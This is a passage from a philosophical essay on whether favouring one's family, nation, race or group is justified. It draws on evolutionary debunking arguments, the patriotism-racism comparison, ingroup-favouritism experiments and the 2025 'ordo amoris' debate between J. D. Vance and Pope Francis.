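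### People who cannot help each other's children

Parfit's argument applies only when everyone in a group favours their own people and those people all end up worse off as a result. Suppose you can give 4 units of benefit to your daughter or 6 to a girl in a distant village, whose parents cannot help your daughter. If you help the girl, your daughter gets nothing. If you favour your daughter, you follow ordinary morality without defeating any of your aims.

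Parfit saw this limit. He considered treating every choice between one's own people and others as a single large dilemma. If we all became impartial, most people's children would probably do better, but those of the rich and powerful would not. We could follow Rawls and require the rich to choose without knowing that they are rich, but Parfit thought he was not entitled to do this, because he was arguing with people who already held a moral view. Saying that the poor children's gains matter more than the rich children's losses would assume the impartiality he was trying to establish.

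The argument is therefore strongest among people who can affect each other's families, such as neighbours who share a lake, and weakest between rich families and poor ones abroad, where impartial concern would change the most. It doesn't distinguish between grounds for favouring people, since Parfit's list of special obligations includes benefactors and colleagues as well as children. If many people each owned a dose of medicine, and each dose would do more good for another owner's benefactor than for the owner's own, they ought to exchange doses. But you have the only dose, and the stranger has no friend who could help your former neighbour in return, so favouring the neighbour isn't self-defeating, though it may still be wrong.

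### What natural selection explains

The evolutionary argument has no such limit, because it concerns the convictions themselves. In *Ethics and Intuitions*, Singer (2005) takes up David Hume's remark that people do not love mankind as such, but love others for their personal qualities, their services or some relation to themselves. Singer gives each of these an evolutionary explanation. Genes that make animals favour close relatives tend to spread. Animals that return favours do well if they can refuse to help cheats, and a monkey that does not return another's grooming may be attacked. Admirable personal qualities are likely to benefit us or our group. Hume's list matches the three grounds fairly closely, although personal qualities cover only part of what people mean by shared interests.

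Singer also describes a story that the psychologist Jonathan Haidt told people. Julie and Mark, a brother and sister, sleep together once while travelling. They use two kinds of contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Most people quickly say that this was wrong and mention inbreeding or emotional harm. When they remember that the story rules these out, many say they can't explain why it is wrong but just know that it is. Singer concludes that the intuition came first and the reasons were an attempt to justify it. If such intuitions are left over from our evolutionary past, he sees no reason to give them authority in ethics.

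Explaining a belief does not normally discredit it. Evolution helps to explain why we notice cliffs, but noticing them helped our ancestors only because the cliffs were there. The evolutionary explanation of family feeling seems different, because a mother who thought she owed her children special care would probably have left more descendants than one who did not, whether or not she owed them anything. The philosopher Sharon Street argued in 2006 that this kind of explanation threatens all our moral beliefs if we take them to describe objective truths, because it would be an extraordinary coincidence if natural selection, which operates regardless of moral truth, had led us to it.

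In *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, de Lazari-Radek and Singer (2012) accept much of Street's argument but make an exception for Sidgwick's principle that everyone's good matters equally. People who act on this principle sacrifice their own interests for strangers, so selection should have worked against it. De Lazari-Radek and Singer suggest we know it through reason. Our ancestors evolved the ability to reason because it solved practical problems, but it also lets us discover truths that don't help us survive.

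Singer and de Lazari-Radek used the evolutionary argument mainly against egoism, which Sidgwick had reluctantly found as rational as impartial benevolence. Roger Crisp objected that selection favours a mixture of concern for oneself and for one's relatives, not pure egoism. In their reply, *Doing Our Best for Hedonistic Utilitarianism* (2016), they concede that evolution would not select for egoism as such, but insist that looking after oneself usually helps one's genes to spread, whereas making sacrifices for strangers usually doesn't. Crisp's objection strengthens the evolutionary case against partiality toward relatives, since selection should produce exactly that partiality.

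Hooker offered an intuition that does not fit the evolutionary explanation, namely that we ought to give a large benefit to an old relative who can no longer have children rather than a small benefit to a young one who can. Singer and de Lazari-Radek answer that an impartial person would do the same, because the old relative gains more. They suspect that if we still favoured her over a stranger who would gain even more, it would be because we learn our morality from parents and elders, who benefit from it. This might account for a duty to look after ageing parents, but it does not explain why parents think they have duties to their children.

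Another objection is that belief in impartiality may have an evolutionary explanation too, as Mozi's traveller suggests. If people like to entrust their families to someone who cares about everybody, then sincerely believing in impartial concern could have won our ancestors useful allies, as long as they didn't act on it too often. This is speculative, but so is the claim that nothing of the kind happened. Singer and de Lazari-Radek themselves call their argument "persuasive but not decisive".

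### Whether pain is bad

Kahane (2014), in *Evolution and Impartiality*, warns against "comforting just not so stories" about what evolution cannot explain. But he grants, for the sake of argument, that it explains our partiality and does not explain belief in equal concern. He objects that equal concern gives no guidance until we know what is good or bad for people. If we give the medicine to the stranger because she would gain 6 units, we must know what counts as a gain. Most people would start with relief from pain. Yet few beliefs are easier to explain by natural selection than the belief that pain is bad, since a creature that enjoyed being injured would leave few descendants.

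So if the evolutionary argument discredits special concern for our children, it seems to discredit our belief that pain is bad too. We might be left with only unusual views of the good life, such as the view that it consists in ascetic contemplation of deep philosophical truths. De Lazari-Radek and Singer had anticipated this objection, replying that if every theory of well-being has an evolutionary explanation, none has an advantage and the debate between them is unchanged. Kahane compares this to followers of a cult who disagree about why their leader is great. If they learn that someone brainwashed them all into thinking so, they should not simply resume the discussion.

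Kahane considers several ways to rescue the belief that pain is bad and argues that a partialist can use each of them too.

| Defence of "pain is bad" | A partialist's version |
|---|---|
| We can confirm it by reflection, whatever its origin | Many people still think, on reflection, that they owe their own children more |
| Pain really is bad, so by making us avoid it evolution led us to a true belief | Parents really do owe their children more, so by making them care evolution led them to a true belief |
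| What is good or bad depends on our attitudes, and we hate pain | What we ought to do depends on our attitudes, and we love our children |

The second defence assumes that pain is bad in order to show that we are right to think so. This may look circular, but it is also hard to show that our eyesight is reliable without trusting any of our senses, and few people give up on eyesight for that reason. Kahane argues that, whether or not the defence succeeds, it works as well for partiality as for pain.

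In 2014, de Lazari-Radek and Singer answered that we had no need to evolve the belief that pain is bad, because pain already makes us want to avoid it. The belief that incest is wrong is different, since it may restrain people who feel tempted. In *Evolution and utilitarianism* (2018), Jaquet replies that most people already find incest disgusting, so this answer would protect that belief as well. It would also protect partiality, because most parents hardly need a moral belief to make them feed their children. Jaquet adds that we may have evolved a dislike of pain that then led to the belief that pain is bad, in which case the belief's origin would still be suspect.

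Bramble (2017), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments and Our Shared Hatred of Pain*, reverses the usual evolutionary explanation of why we hate pain. Our distant ancestors may have felt nothing when they were injured but already hated pain, because it is bad and even simple creatures can tell. When chance mutations made injury painful for some of them, those animals avoided injury and left more offspring. Bramble's evidence is that pain feels worth hating, rather than like something we merely happen to dislike. That is true of most pain, but some people with brain damage report that they feel pain and do not mind it, so the hatred may be separate from the feeling.

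If Bramble is right, the belief that pain is bad has a defence that partiality lacks. I may be able to tell what is bad about pain by feeling it, but I can't tell by looking at my daughter that her pain matters more than another girl's. A partialist can reply that her pain doesn't matter more in itself, but that I have a stronger reason to relieve it because she is my daughter. That reply may be correct, but it needs support from something other than how pain feels.

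Jaquet proposes a compromise in which moral truths are objective, but what is good for a person depends on that person's attitudes. Pain is then bad for us because we dislike it, and it doesn't matter that evolution gave us the dislike. Equal concern remains an objective truth that we know by reason. This answers Kahane without contradiction. But a partialist will ask why my attitudes can determine what is good for me but not whom I have most reason to help.

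In *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, which shares its title with de Lazari-Radek and Singer's paper, Crisp (2025) argues that even concern for relatives can resist the evolutionary argument. Sidgwick thought it was certainly not self-evident that we owe more to our own children than to others who depend on us just as much. Crisp suspects that the vast majority of rational people would disagree. He also questions de Lazari-Radek and Singer's appeal to agreement between the world's moral traditions, including Confucianism. Most of these traditions base their teachings about kindness on roles or reciprocity, and Mencius is unlikely to have welcomed being counted as a supporter of equal concern.

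Crisp has become more suspicious of self-interest than he used to be. He imagines one planet where rational beings throw away well-being for no reason, and another where they readily sacrifice their own good for others and don't care whose good it is. The first group seems to him more clearly irrational. However, the principle he finds undeniable is only that, other things being equal, we have a reason to produce more happiness. He says that partiality to friends or relatives might sometimes outweigh this reason. A father who saves his daughter instead of a stranger with longer to live gives up some well-being, but he has a reason to do so.

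### Which grounds are most exposed

If the evolutionary argument works at all, it is strongest against kinship as a reason for favouring someone. Natural selection explains our love for relatives well, and the independent arguments for favouring someone merely because of descent were already weak. Evolution may also explain why people love an adopted child, since growing up in the same home is one of the cues humans use to recognise kin. But adoptive parents have other reasons to put their child first, including the child's dependence on them and the years they have spent together. An argument against trusting our feelings does not remove these reasons, though a critic may suspect that we find them convincing only because of those feelings.

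Selection also explains loyalty to partners whose success benefits us. But Gauthier's argument for cooperation depends on the assumption that each person has reason to pursue their own interests, not on loyalty. De Lazari-Radek and Singer set out to discredit that assumption. If they succeeded, Gauthier's bargainers would no longer have their usual reason to bargain.

Trivers was probably right that gratitude for good will grew out of the exchange of favours. But Singer traces fairness to the same source. Animals that groom each other have to distinguish those who return the favour from those who cheat, and he thinks crude notions of fairness developed from this. An impartialist who dismisses gratitude because of its origin may therefore have to distrust fairness too. A utilitarian can perhaps accept this, since the principle of equal concern for everyone's good does not refer to fairness.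 It is harder for Rawls and Scanlon to accept, because they derive morality from what people would agree to on fair terms.

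## Favouring one's own nation, race or group

Someone who rescues his sister before a stranger usually thinks that "she is my sister" is reason enough. Suppose a white man gives his only dose of medicine to a white stranger instead of a black stranger who would gain more from it, and explains, "He is of my race." This reason is agent-relative too, and the man may agree that black people can favour one another. As Hugh LaFollette points out in *Morality and Personal Relationships*, a racist's principles can be general, since she can claim they would apply to her even if she were not white. Partialists who accept the brother's reason and reject the white man's must say what siblings have that members of a race lack. They must also decide whether a nation is more like a family or a race, a question Thomas Hurka raises in *The justification of national partiality* (1997).

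### Gomberg's comparison

Gomberg (1990), in *Patriotism is like racism*, argued that favouring compatriots is morally like favouring one's own race. Many patriots are moderate, in that they put compatriots first but accept that foreigners have rights nobody may violate. But a racist could be moderate in the same way. An employer might never insult or cheat anyone, yet hire white applicants whenever he can and give only to charities that help white people. Most of us would still call him a racist. If his restraint doesn't excuse him, a patriot who hires only compatriots needs an excuse other than restraint.

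Perhaps the difference is that racists have false beliefs about other people. McMahan, in *The Limits of National Partiality*, observes that racists seldom think skin colour matters in itself, but treat it as a sign of intelligence or good character. They must therefore favour people either for their colour, which is a real but unimportant shared trait, or for their character, to which colour is a hopeless guide because every race includes people with and without the virtues in question. McMahan thinks racists half know this and deceive themselves because they enjoy feeling superior. Nationalists who believe in a superior "national character" make a similar mistake, although a common upbringing does make compatriots somewhat alike.

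This criticism doesn't apply to a racist who admits that all races are equally clever and honest, but favours his own simply because it is his. The moderate patriot most resembles this kind of racist, so Gomberg's comparison still needs an answer. Richard Arneson examined several recent arguments for patriotism in *Is Patriotism Immoral?* and found them all inadequate. He suggests that without a good argument for patriotism, we should consider *cosmopolitanism*, the view that national borders have no moral significance of their own.

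### Three defences of loyalty

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on patriotism describes work by Andrew Oldenquist and Alasdair MacIntyre as early signs of renewed interest in the subject in the 1980s. Oldenquist argued in 1982 that much of morality consists of loyalties rather than abstract principles. If a woman loves her country only because it is free and beautiful, she should love any equally free and beautiful country as much, and switch to a better one if she finds it. A loyal patriot does neither, because it matters to her that the country is hers. Oldenquist thought concern for humanity is itself a loyalty, to a very large group.

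This is a good description of loyalty, but it fits the moderate racist just as well. Oldenquist could say that our wider loyalties should restrain our narrower ones. That would rule out racist brutality, but it wouldn't explain why the racist may not favour his own race in small matters when the patriot may favour her own nation.

In his 1984 lecture "Is Patriotism a Virtue?", MacIntyre argued that morality itself may depend on loyalty to a community. He held that people learn morality as the morality of a particular community, that its rules make sense only in view of the goods its members share, and that they need one another's support to keep to them. Someone who stands back from his community to judge it impartially may therefore lose his morality altogether. MacIntyre thought patriots could still oppose their rulers, and gave the example of Adam von Trott, a German diplomat who joined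 the conspiracy against Hitler out of loyalty to Germany.

But people can apply what they learn at home more widely. A girl who learns arithmetic in a village school can use it to check a foreign bank's accounts, and she can be honest with foreigners after learning honesty from her neighbours. Some communities also teach morality badly. A boy from a Mafia family may learn courage and generosity from his uncles and might have no moral support without them, but he would still do well to stand back and judge them. MacIntyre himself accepted that patriotism is a permanent source of moral danger.

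David Miller defended national loyalty more cautiously in *On Nationality* (1995). He thinks national identity makes people more willing to support democracy and pay for one another's welfare. In *Reasonable partiality towards compatriots*, Miller (2005) argues that a relationship can create special duties only if it is valuable in itself, the duties are an essential part of it, and it does not rest on injustice. A gang that lives by robbery fails the last condition, as does a white supremacist movement whose members value their race mainly because it lets them look down on others. Most nations have committed injustices, but they could stop and still be nations.

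Nationality less obviously meets the condition about value. Millions of people care about it, but that isn't enough, since millions have cared about race too. Hoogvliet (2011), in *Patriotic Bias and Institutional Coercion*, accepts that compatriots have duties of the kind Miller describes, but thinks they are weak and that other duties can easily outweigh them. If so, they might justify buying a local farmer's apples instead of a foreigner's when the two need the money about equally, but not the way rich countries now divide their budgets between their own citizens and the world's poor.

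### Having something in common

McMahan criticises the idea that we have reason to favour our compatriots, most of whom are strangers to us, because of what we share with them. Some similarities plainly don't matter, such as a shared tendency to overestimate the number of dots on a screen. Shared values seem more likely to matter. He thinks that two fans of *Star Trek* have a slightly more significant bond than two fans of the Chicago Bulls, because the programme appeals to people with certain interests and ideals, while a Bulls fan who moves to Houston may soon support the Rockets instead.

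Shared values are a poor basis for favouring a nation, because many of your compatriots will lack your values and many foreigners will hold them. If you care about religious freedom, you have more in common with a dissident abroad than with a bigoted neighbour. Shared values also can't support a duty to favour someone. McMahan imagines two philosophers who both prize rational argument and are good at it. They might be permitted to favour each other now and then, but if this were a duty, either of them could escape it by converting to mysticism.

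Shared values give people a better reason to favour members of their political party than members of their nation or race, because people join parties for their values. But a party member who favoured people for their values would also have to favour sympathisers who never joined. Shared values don't explain why people may favour their families, since a Catholic grandmother has as much reason to look after an atheist grandson as a Catholic one.

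McMahan allows an exception for groups whose members are excluded or persecuted. Many deaf Americans feel a strong solidarity with other deaf people, and he thinks they are entitled to it because they share an exclusion from much of American life, though he considers deafness itself no more morally significant than being left-handed. Members of a persecuted race may help one another on the same basis. Their common fate is a shared interest, so this reasoning does not justify racial pride among people who are not persecuted.

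This may not cover everything that people mean by racial solidarity. In *My Race Problem and Ours*, the Harvard law professor Randall Kennedy asks whether he, as a black American, should feel a special affection for other black people, and notes that many people would think something was wrong with him if he didn't. Howze, in *On Racial Kinship*, takes Kennedy to believe that racial kinship is mostly irrational and sometimes immoral, and defends such feelings among African Americans against him. On McMahan's account, African Americans have a good reason to stand together for as long as discrimination lasts, but the reason would also extend to a mistreated immigrant of another race.

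### Having done something together

Hurka bases partiality on what people have done rather than what they are like. He proposes that a shared history gives people reason to be partial if it consists of doing good together, for one another or for others, or of suffering together. Two nurses who kept a clinic open through an epidemic have a lasting reason to care about each other, but two guards who ran a prison camp together don't, however fondly they remember it. How much partiality is justified depends on how closely people's lives have been joined and how much good they have done. Spouses share far more of their lives than compatriots do, but citizens who pay for a public health service together save a great many lives.

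This answers Gomberg directly, because the citizens of a country have often done things together, while white people as such never have. Hurka's test also explains why the black residents of Montgomery, Alabama, who walked to work for a year during the bus boycott of 1955–56 had a bond that did not depend on colour and that white supporters of the boycott shared.

The test is harder to apply than it looks. Many countries built their hospitals partly with the profits of conquest or slavery, so one has to decide how to weigh the harm against the good, and whether people now alive share in either. A woman who became a citizen last week has taken no part in her country's history, but few patriots would say she has a weaker claim on them than someone whose family arrived centuries ago. Members of a political party and their opponents will disagree, with equal certainty, about whether the members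 have done good together. Even gangs can have mixed records, as when Japan's largest crime syndicate handed out food and water to survivors of the 1995 Kobe earthquake.

As Brewer-Davis explains, Kolodny's 2010 chapter, *Which Relationships Justify Partiality?*, sought a principle that would justify partiality among families and friends but not among white separatists or people with the same blood type. His idea of resonance, which bases reasons for partiality on a history of encounters, works well for people who know each other. For those who have never met, he adds a second principle about having a similar personal history or situation. Two people who have each spent years trying to cure cancer, or who went to the same school, have a reason for solidarity because each has a reason to care about the research or the school. Compatriots can also have such a reason if they have reason to care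 about the institutions they grew up with. Having a particular blood type gives a person no reason to care about it, so sharing one gives two people no reason for solidarity, and the same seems true of skin colour.

Pirates and prison gangs are harder cases for Kolodny because their members do help one another. He classes their relationships as negative, since the members come together to harm outsiders. He thinks their crimes call for them to feel guilty, make amends and keep away from their accomplices. Brewer-Davis objects that one pirate may have nursed another through scurvy, and the other may have carved him a peg leg in return. She thinks they have good reason to look after each other, whatever they did to their victims.

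Brewer-Davis seems right about the two pirates, but her example supports gratitude to a shipmate rather than loyalty to the ship. It gives no reason to favour a pirate who joined yesterday and has nursed nobody. Similarly, many supposed examples of patriotism, such as a soldier's devotion to the men in his platoon, show loyalty to particular people rather than to a country.

### Owing something to the group

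McMahan accepts that people have special duties to their compatriots, but he derives them from two debts. The first is one of fair play. Compatriots usually take part in the same political and economic schemes and together keep a language and a culture going, so each should do a share of the work. The second is a debt of gratitude to the nation itself, which has given its members the language they think in and much of what makes their lives worth living. McMahan thinks a nation can deserve this gratitude without being better than its neighbours, just as a man may owe gratitude to parents who were nothing special.

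On this account, we owe gratitude to the nation and not directly to its members, whom we should help when that helps the nation to flourish. Hoogvliet replies that we can meet this obligation without favouring compatriots. Someone grateful for Hungarian poetry could do so by translating it for foreigners. In the medicine case, if the 4 units would go to a compatriot you have never met and the 6 units to a foreigner, it is hard to see how choosing the compatriot would do much for the nation.

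A different problem with fair play is that the people it favours are not always fellow citizens. An article from the Niskanen Center, an American think tank, points out that if we owe people help in proportion to what they contribute to our good, Americans have especially strong obligations to manufacturers in Mexico and to Asian chief executives in Silicon Valley. A patriot can reply that fairness depends on doing one's share of a common scheme, not on the size of the benefit. But such a scheme includes resident foreigners who pay their taxes, and may leave out citizens who have lived abroad since childhood.

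The philosopher Michael Blake's argument fits these boundaries better. States force people to obey laws that shape their prospects in life. Since coercion normally wrongs people, a state must be able to justify its laws to everyone subject to them, including those who do worst under them. Blake concludes that a state owes everyone subject to its laws a concern about inequality that it does not owe to other people. Hoogvliet defends this view but adds that international institutions also coerce people, though less severely, so citizens of rich countries owe foreigners something similar but weaker. Like Goodin's account of assigned responsibility, Blake's argument starts from equal respect for everyone. It justifies special treatment for people who live under the same laws, but not for people who merely share a race or belong to the same stateless nation.

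| Proposed basis | Family | Nation | Race | Political party | Criminal gang |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared values | Often absent | Too loose a fit | No | Yes | Yes, but bad ones |
| Good done together (Hurka) | Usually | Often, with serious harm as well | Only among those who acted together | Its opponents will disagree | Rarely |
| Encounters or a common situation (Kolodny) | Yes | Through common institutions | Perhaps through common mistreatment | Through a common aim | No, because of the harm to outsiders |
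| Valuable and not built on injustice (Miller) | Yes | Usually | Not when it depends on looking down on others | Usually | No |
| Fair play or gratitude (McMahan) | Yes | Yes | No common scheme | Among active members | No, if the scheme must be just |

*What each proposal seems to imply about five kinds of group.*

All these proposals can explain why nations differ from races, so Gomberg's comparison fails as a general claim. But they justify favouring compatriots by common work, common institutions or benefits received, not by nationality itself. Where all three are missing, as between an emigrant's grandson and the country whose football team he supports, the patriot has no better answer than the moderate racist. The proposals about history and debts also don't easily explain why parents may favour their newborn baby, who has done nothing with anyone. Parents have other reasons to put their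 baby first, such as its dependence on them, but those reasons don't support favouring adult compatriots.

### Extra help and extra harm

Even a good reason to favour someone has limits. McMahan thinks a parent who can't save all three children may save her own child instead of two others, but may not kill an innocent child whose organs would save two of her own. Each case involves three children, but in the second she would be causing harm rather than failing to prevent it. He concludes that the same restriction applies to compatriots and is probably stricter, since nationality is a weaker tie. A government may therefore vaccinate its own citizens first, but it may not test a dangerous vaccine on foreigners to benefit its citizens. Miller similarly gives compatriots extra weight in deciding whom to help but requires us to respect everyone's human rights.

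This limit rules out much of what nationalists, gangs and racists have done, but it does not separate acceptable groups from unacceptable ones. A landlord who charges no one more than a fair rent but gives white tenants a discount harms nobody in McMahan's sense, and a benefactor who pays university fees only for white students takes nothing from anyone else, yet both are objectionable. We therefore also need a test of which relationships justify favouritism.

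It is also often unclear which side of the line an action falls on. When border guards turn back a man who has come to look for work, a nationalist will say that the country has declined to give him a benefit, while the man may say that people with guns stopped a willing farmer from hiring him. Giving fellow citizens priority over the rest of the world, as J. D. Vance did in the 2025 dispute over the "order of love", does not settle which description is correct.

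War is the hardest case for the usual view that duties to those close to us can never override serious duties not to harm others. Lazar rejects that view in *Associative Duties and the Ethics of Killing in War*. He argues that even in a justified war, soldiers inevitably kill some people who have done too little to lose their right to life. Pacifists conclude that no war is justified. Lazar thinks that the duty to protect families, friends and comrades can sometimes outweigh the rights of those killed, although it does not permit soldiers to kill civilians intentionally. He cites a survey in which 568 American infantrymen who had fought in Sicily and North Africa said that, apart from wanting to finish the job, they were kept going mainly by solidarity with their group and thoughts of home and loved ones.

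Lazar argues that an army acts for many people at once, each of whom has a duty to protect a few others. He deliberately avoids relying on duties between compatriots. This makes his argument stronger, because hardly anyone doubts that we have duties to our families, but it also means that a nation's moral claim in war comes from the families in it. Gang members have families and comrades too, so to keep them from using the same argument, Lazar must insist that the threat comes from an unjustified attack.

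Emergencies pose a further puzzle for national partiality. If you could save only one of two strangers from a runaway trolley, it would seem odd to choose by nationality. In *Scope Restrictions, National Partiality, and War*, Davis replies that many kinds of partiality apply only in certain settings. You have a reason to help a colleague with his career at your workplace, but not with his second job elsewhere, even if the work is similar. Nationality might likewise give us reasons about taxes and public services but none about whom to save from a trolley. This is plausible, and it means that the weight we should give a compatriot's interests depends on the setting, as it does with Stroud's students.

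### Experiments on favouring a group

In 1970 the social psychologist Henri Tajfel reported that people will favour a group they have belonged to for only a few minutes. In one experiment, 64 boys aged fourteen and fifteen from a school in Bristol estimated how many dots had flashed on a screen. The experimenters divided them at random but told them that the groups reflected their guesses. In another, they told 48 boys that the groups reflected whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky. Each boy then divided money between pairs of other boys, knowing only their code numbers and groups.

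Most boys gave more to members of their own group. One form offered choices ranging from 7 points for a boy in one's own group and 1 for a boy in the other, through 12 and 11, to 19 and 25. A boy who wanted the most points for his own group would have chosen 19 and 25, but boys tended to give up some of their group's gain to keep it ahead. Choosing 12 and 11 instead means taking 7 fewer points for one's own side so that the other side gets 14 fewer, which makes sense only if one gives the other boy's gain a negative weight.

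McMahan has these experiments in mind when he says that warm feelings toward a group are no evidence that membership matters morally. But the experiments may exaggerate how readily people discriminate. *Manufacturing Pessimism*, a critique of several famous experiments, points out that Tajfel's participants had no information about merit, need or past favours, so they could base their choices only on the group labels. They may also have guessed what the experimenters were looking for.

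The Japanese psychologist Toshio Yamagishi also noticed that, although no boy in the experiment could pay himself, each knew that the others were deciding how much to pay him. A boy who assumed that members of a group would look after one another would have seen favouring his own group as part of an exchange. In 1993 Yamagishi and colleagues repeated the experiment but paid some participants a fixed sum, so that nobody else's choices could affect their earnings. These participants did not favour their own group.

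Later, Yamagishi and Nobuhiro Mifune used a *dictator game*, in which one person divides some money and the other has to accept the result. People gave more to members of their own group when both knew they shared a group, but not when only the giver knew. Yamagishi concluded that people expect members of a group to treat one another well, and favour other members partly to remain in good standing.

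Balliet, Wu and De Dreu tested this explanation in 2014 by combining 212 results from experiments on cooperation. They measured favouritism in standard deviations, which allow comparison between different games. The last column of the table converts these into the chance that a randomly chosen decision about a member of one's own group would be more generous than one about an outsider. With no favouritism, it would be 50%.

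| Situation | Favouritism (standard deviations) | Own group treated better |
|---|---|---|
| All experiments | 0.32 | 59% |
| One person decides, as in dictator games | 0.19 | 55% |
| Each person's result depends on the other, as in a prisoner's dilemma | 0.42 | 62% |

*The percentages assume that decisions follow a normal distribution.*

Favouritism was about twice as strong when people depended on each other. It was also stronger when both people knew they belonged to the same group, as Yamagishi predicted, but some remained even when nobody could expect anything in return. Balliet and colleagues also found that people favoured their own group by helping it more rather than by helping outsiders less. In the terms used here, this is partiality and not negative partiality, which makes Tajfel's boys look less typical.

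In 2021 Romano and colleagues had 18,411 people in 42 countries play prisoner's dilemmas with compatriots, with foreigners and with partners whose nationality they didn't know. People cooperated more with compatriots, and to a similar degree across countries. They did so whether their choices were public or private, so protecting one's reputation cannot be the whole explanation. But even someone who chooses in private may expect compatriots to be more cooperative and want to reciprocate.

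More recent studies agree that favouritism is widespread but not that it is inevitable. *Cognitive processes of ingroup favoritism across 20 countries* found it in every country. The odds of a generous choice were 4.57 times as high when people faced a member of their own group. Someone with a 50% chance of being generous to an outsider would therefore have about an 82% chance of being generous to a member of their group. In most of the countries, generous people discriminated more than selfish ones. This counts against the idea that people favour their group only for what they can get back, since selfish people should care most about getting something back.

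*Conflicting identities and cooperation between groups* found no favouritism on average among people in a mentoring programme who could cooperate with someone from their own centre or from another. Of these people, 68% treated both alike, 16% cooperated more with their own centre and 16% more with the other one.

### Kin, partners or friends

These results give little support to the idea that people favour groups because they mistake them for families. People favour fellow admirers of Klee without thinking they are related, and their favouritism changes with what they expect from each other, while their relatedness stays the same. Nationalists' frequent talk of motherlands and brothers may well arouse family feeling, however.

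Who counts as a member can also change within minutes. In a 2005 experiment by Mark Levine and colleagues, Manchester United supporters came across a man who seemed to have hurt himself. Twelve out of thirteen helped him when he wore a United shirt, but only three out of ten did when he wore the shirt of a rival team, Liverpool. When the experimenters first got other United supporters to think about being football fans in general, seven out of ten helped the man in the Liverpool shirt.

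Shared interests explain more, since mutual dependence roughly doubles the effect. Expected good will explains the role of common knowledge, but it is hard to separate from shared interests because people who depend on each other have most reason to care about each other's intentions. Alexander (2024), in *The Open Society as an Enemy*, finds both in the Book of Joshua. When Joshua meets an armed man near Jericho, he asks, "Art thou for us, or for our adversaries?" Some translators make this a question about which side the man belongs to, and others about what he intends.

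Political parties encourage people to give both questions the same answer. Alexander reports that in 2013 the two main parties in the US Congress were further apart than at any time since the end of the Civil War. In a 2015 study, Shanto Iyengar and Sean Westwood asked Americans to choose between two school-leavers for a scholarship. When the candidates were equally qualified, about four in five party supporters chose the one from their own party. Because people choose their party, supporters may see membership of the other party as a sign of ill will, even though a teenager who joined it has done nothing to them.

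The good will we expect from someone is different from the good will he has shown. Your former neighbour took a risk for you, whereas you expect decent treatment from a compatriot you have never met only because of his nationality. If expected good will is what matters, nationality is just evidence of it and should give way to better evidence. A foreigner who has treated you well would then have a better claim to your favour than a compatriot who hasn't. *Trust learning in the repeated trust game*, a meta-analysis, suggests that people do respond to better evidence. In 21 experiments that compared people's own groups with others, participants entrusted more money to partners who had returned more of it, and group membership made no clear difference to how strongly they responded.

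Correct expectations of good will do not justify favouritism either. Suppose white residents of a segregated town can rely on white neighbours to lend them money and find them jobs, because everyone there has always behaved that way. Each white resident accurately expects more good will from white people than from black people, and would lose something by breaking the custom. The black residents have just as much reason to complain as they would if those expectations were false.

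## Whether wider concern weakens concern for those nearby

Some people complain that those who care about outsiders neglect the people close to them. US Vice President J. D. Vance made this complaint in January 2025, while defending the Trump administration's immigration policy on Fox News. RealClearReligion's *Ordering Our Loves for the Good of All* (2025) quotes him as calling it "a very Christian concept" that you love your family first, then your neighbour, your community and your fellow citizens, and only then the rest of the world. Patheos' *The Order of Love* also quotes him as saying that much of the far left has "completely inverted that". When critics objected, he told them to google *ordo amoris*, Latin for "the order of love".

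Vance claims that people closer to us should come first, and that many people on the left put them last. The first claim is moral and the second is factual, and either could be true without the other. According to ChurchLeaders' *Was What Vance Told Hannity About Immigration Actually a ‘Christian Concept’?*, he also said that putting fellow citizens first "doesn't mean you hate people from outside", so he was defending partiality toward Americans, not negative partiality toward foreigners.

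In a February letter to the bishops of the United States, Pope Francis (2025) wrote that "Christian love is not a concentric expansion of interests". He did not name Vance, but Michigan Public (2025) reported that the letter seemed to be a response to him. Francis thought we discover the true order of love by meditating on the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which a traveller stops to help a foreigner whom robbers have left half dead. He accepted that a nation may protect itself from violent criminals and regulate migration, but he objected to deporting people who had fled poverty or persecution.

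The parable shows that a stranger can have a claim on us, but in it that claim doesn't compete with anyone else's. The Samaritan has no sick child waiting at home. Someone who agreed with Vance could admire the Samaritan and still think that, if he'd had a sick child at home, he should have hurried past.

Catholics disagreed about which man had tradition on his side. A commentator quoted in TaxProf Blog's *Pope Leo Teaches a Lesson From Jesus That JD Vance Should Listen* (2025) thought Vance had "a solid case in terms of very old teaching", which Catholic moral theologians repeated into the 1960s. Since the Second Vatican Council ended in 1965, church leaders have stressed the parable of the Good Samaritan more. In *Revisiting the Ordo Amoris* (2026), the theologian Stephen Pope argues that any Christian ordering of love must now give high priority to the very poor, at home and abroad.

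Vance has since relied on a different argument. According to the National Catholic Reporter (2026), he writes in his memoir *Communion*, published in June 2026, that a Christian politician's role is to preserve "the very social cohesion that makes charity and generosity possible", and that large-scale immigration can erode it. This resembles Miller's argument that national identity makes people more willing to pay for one another's welfare. Vance's argument depends on the effects of immigration, and an impartial person could accept it if the evidence were good enough, though she would also count what the migrants lose.

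### What Aquinas said

The phrase *ordo amoris* goes back to Augustine, who wrote around the year 400. He held that we ought to love everyone equally but, since we cannot do good to everyone, should chiefly help those whom "a kind of chance" has brought close to us. Goodin similarly holds that we should care about everyone equally but divide up the work of looking after them.

The thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas discussed Augustine's remark in *The Summa Theologica*. He called it unreasonable to hold, as some did, that we should love everyone equally and favour those close to us only in what we do for them, because he believed our feelings should match our duties. He thought we should wish everyone the same good, which is eternal happiness, but love some people more intensely. In this respect Aquinas sounds like a partialist, while Augustine sounds like an impartialist.

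Aquinas thought each tie takes priority in its own matters, so he did not rank everyone on a single scale from family to foreigners. He thought we should put relatives first in providing the necessities of life, fellow citizens first in civic affairs, and fellow soldiers first on the battlefield, where a man should obey his officer rather than his father. Davis's view that nationality gives us reasons about taxes but not about runaway trolleys is a modern version of this.

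Aquinas thought we should honour our benefactors more than the people we have helped, because benefactors are a source of good to us. But we naturally feel more warmly toward those we have helped, as poets love their own poems. That would explain why the drum teacher in Lange and Brandt's example is so attached to a pupil who has done little for her.

His account of parents combines kinship with good will. He says that we should normally repay our parents before other benefactors because no one else gives us as much. He also thought that, strictly speaking, a man should love his father more than his mother, because the father is the active cause of a child and the mother supplies only the matter. This biology is wrong, since both parents contribute genes and the mother also carries the child. Descent therefore gives no reason to love the father more, and a child would usually owe the mother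 at least as much gratitude.

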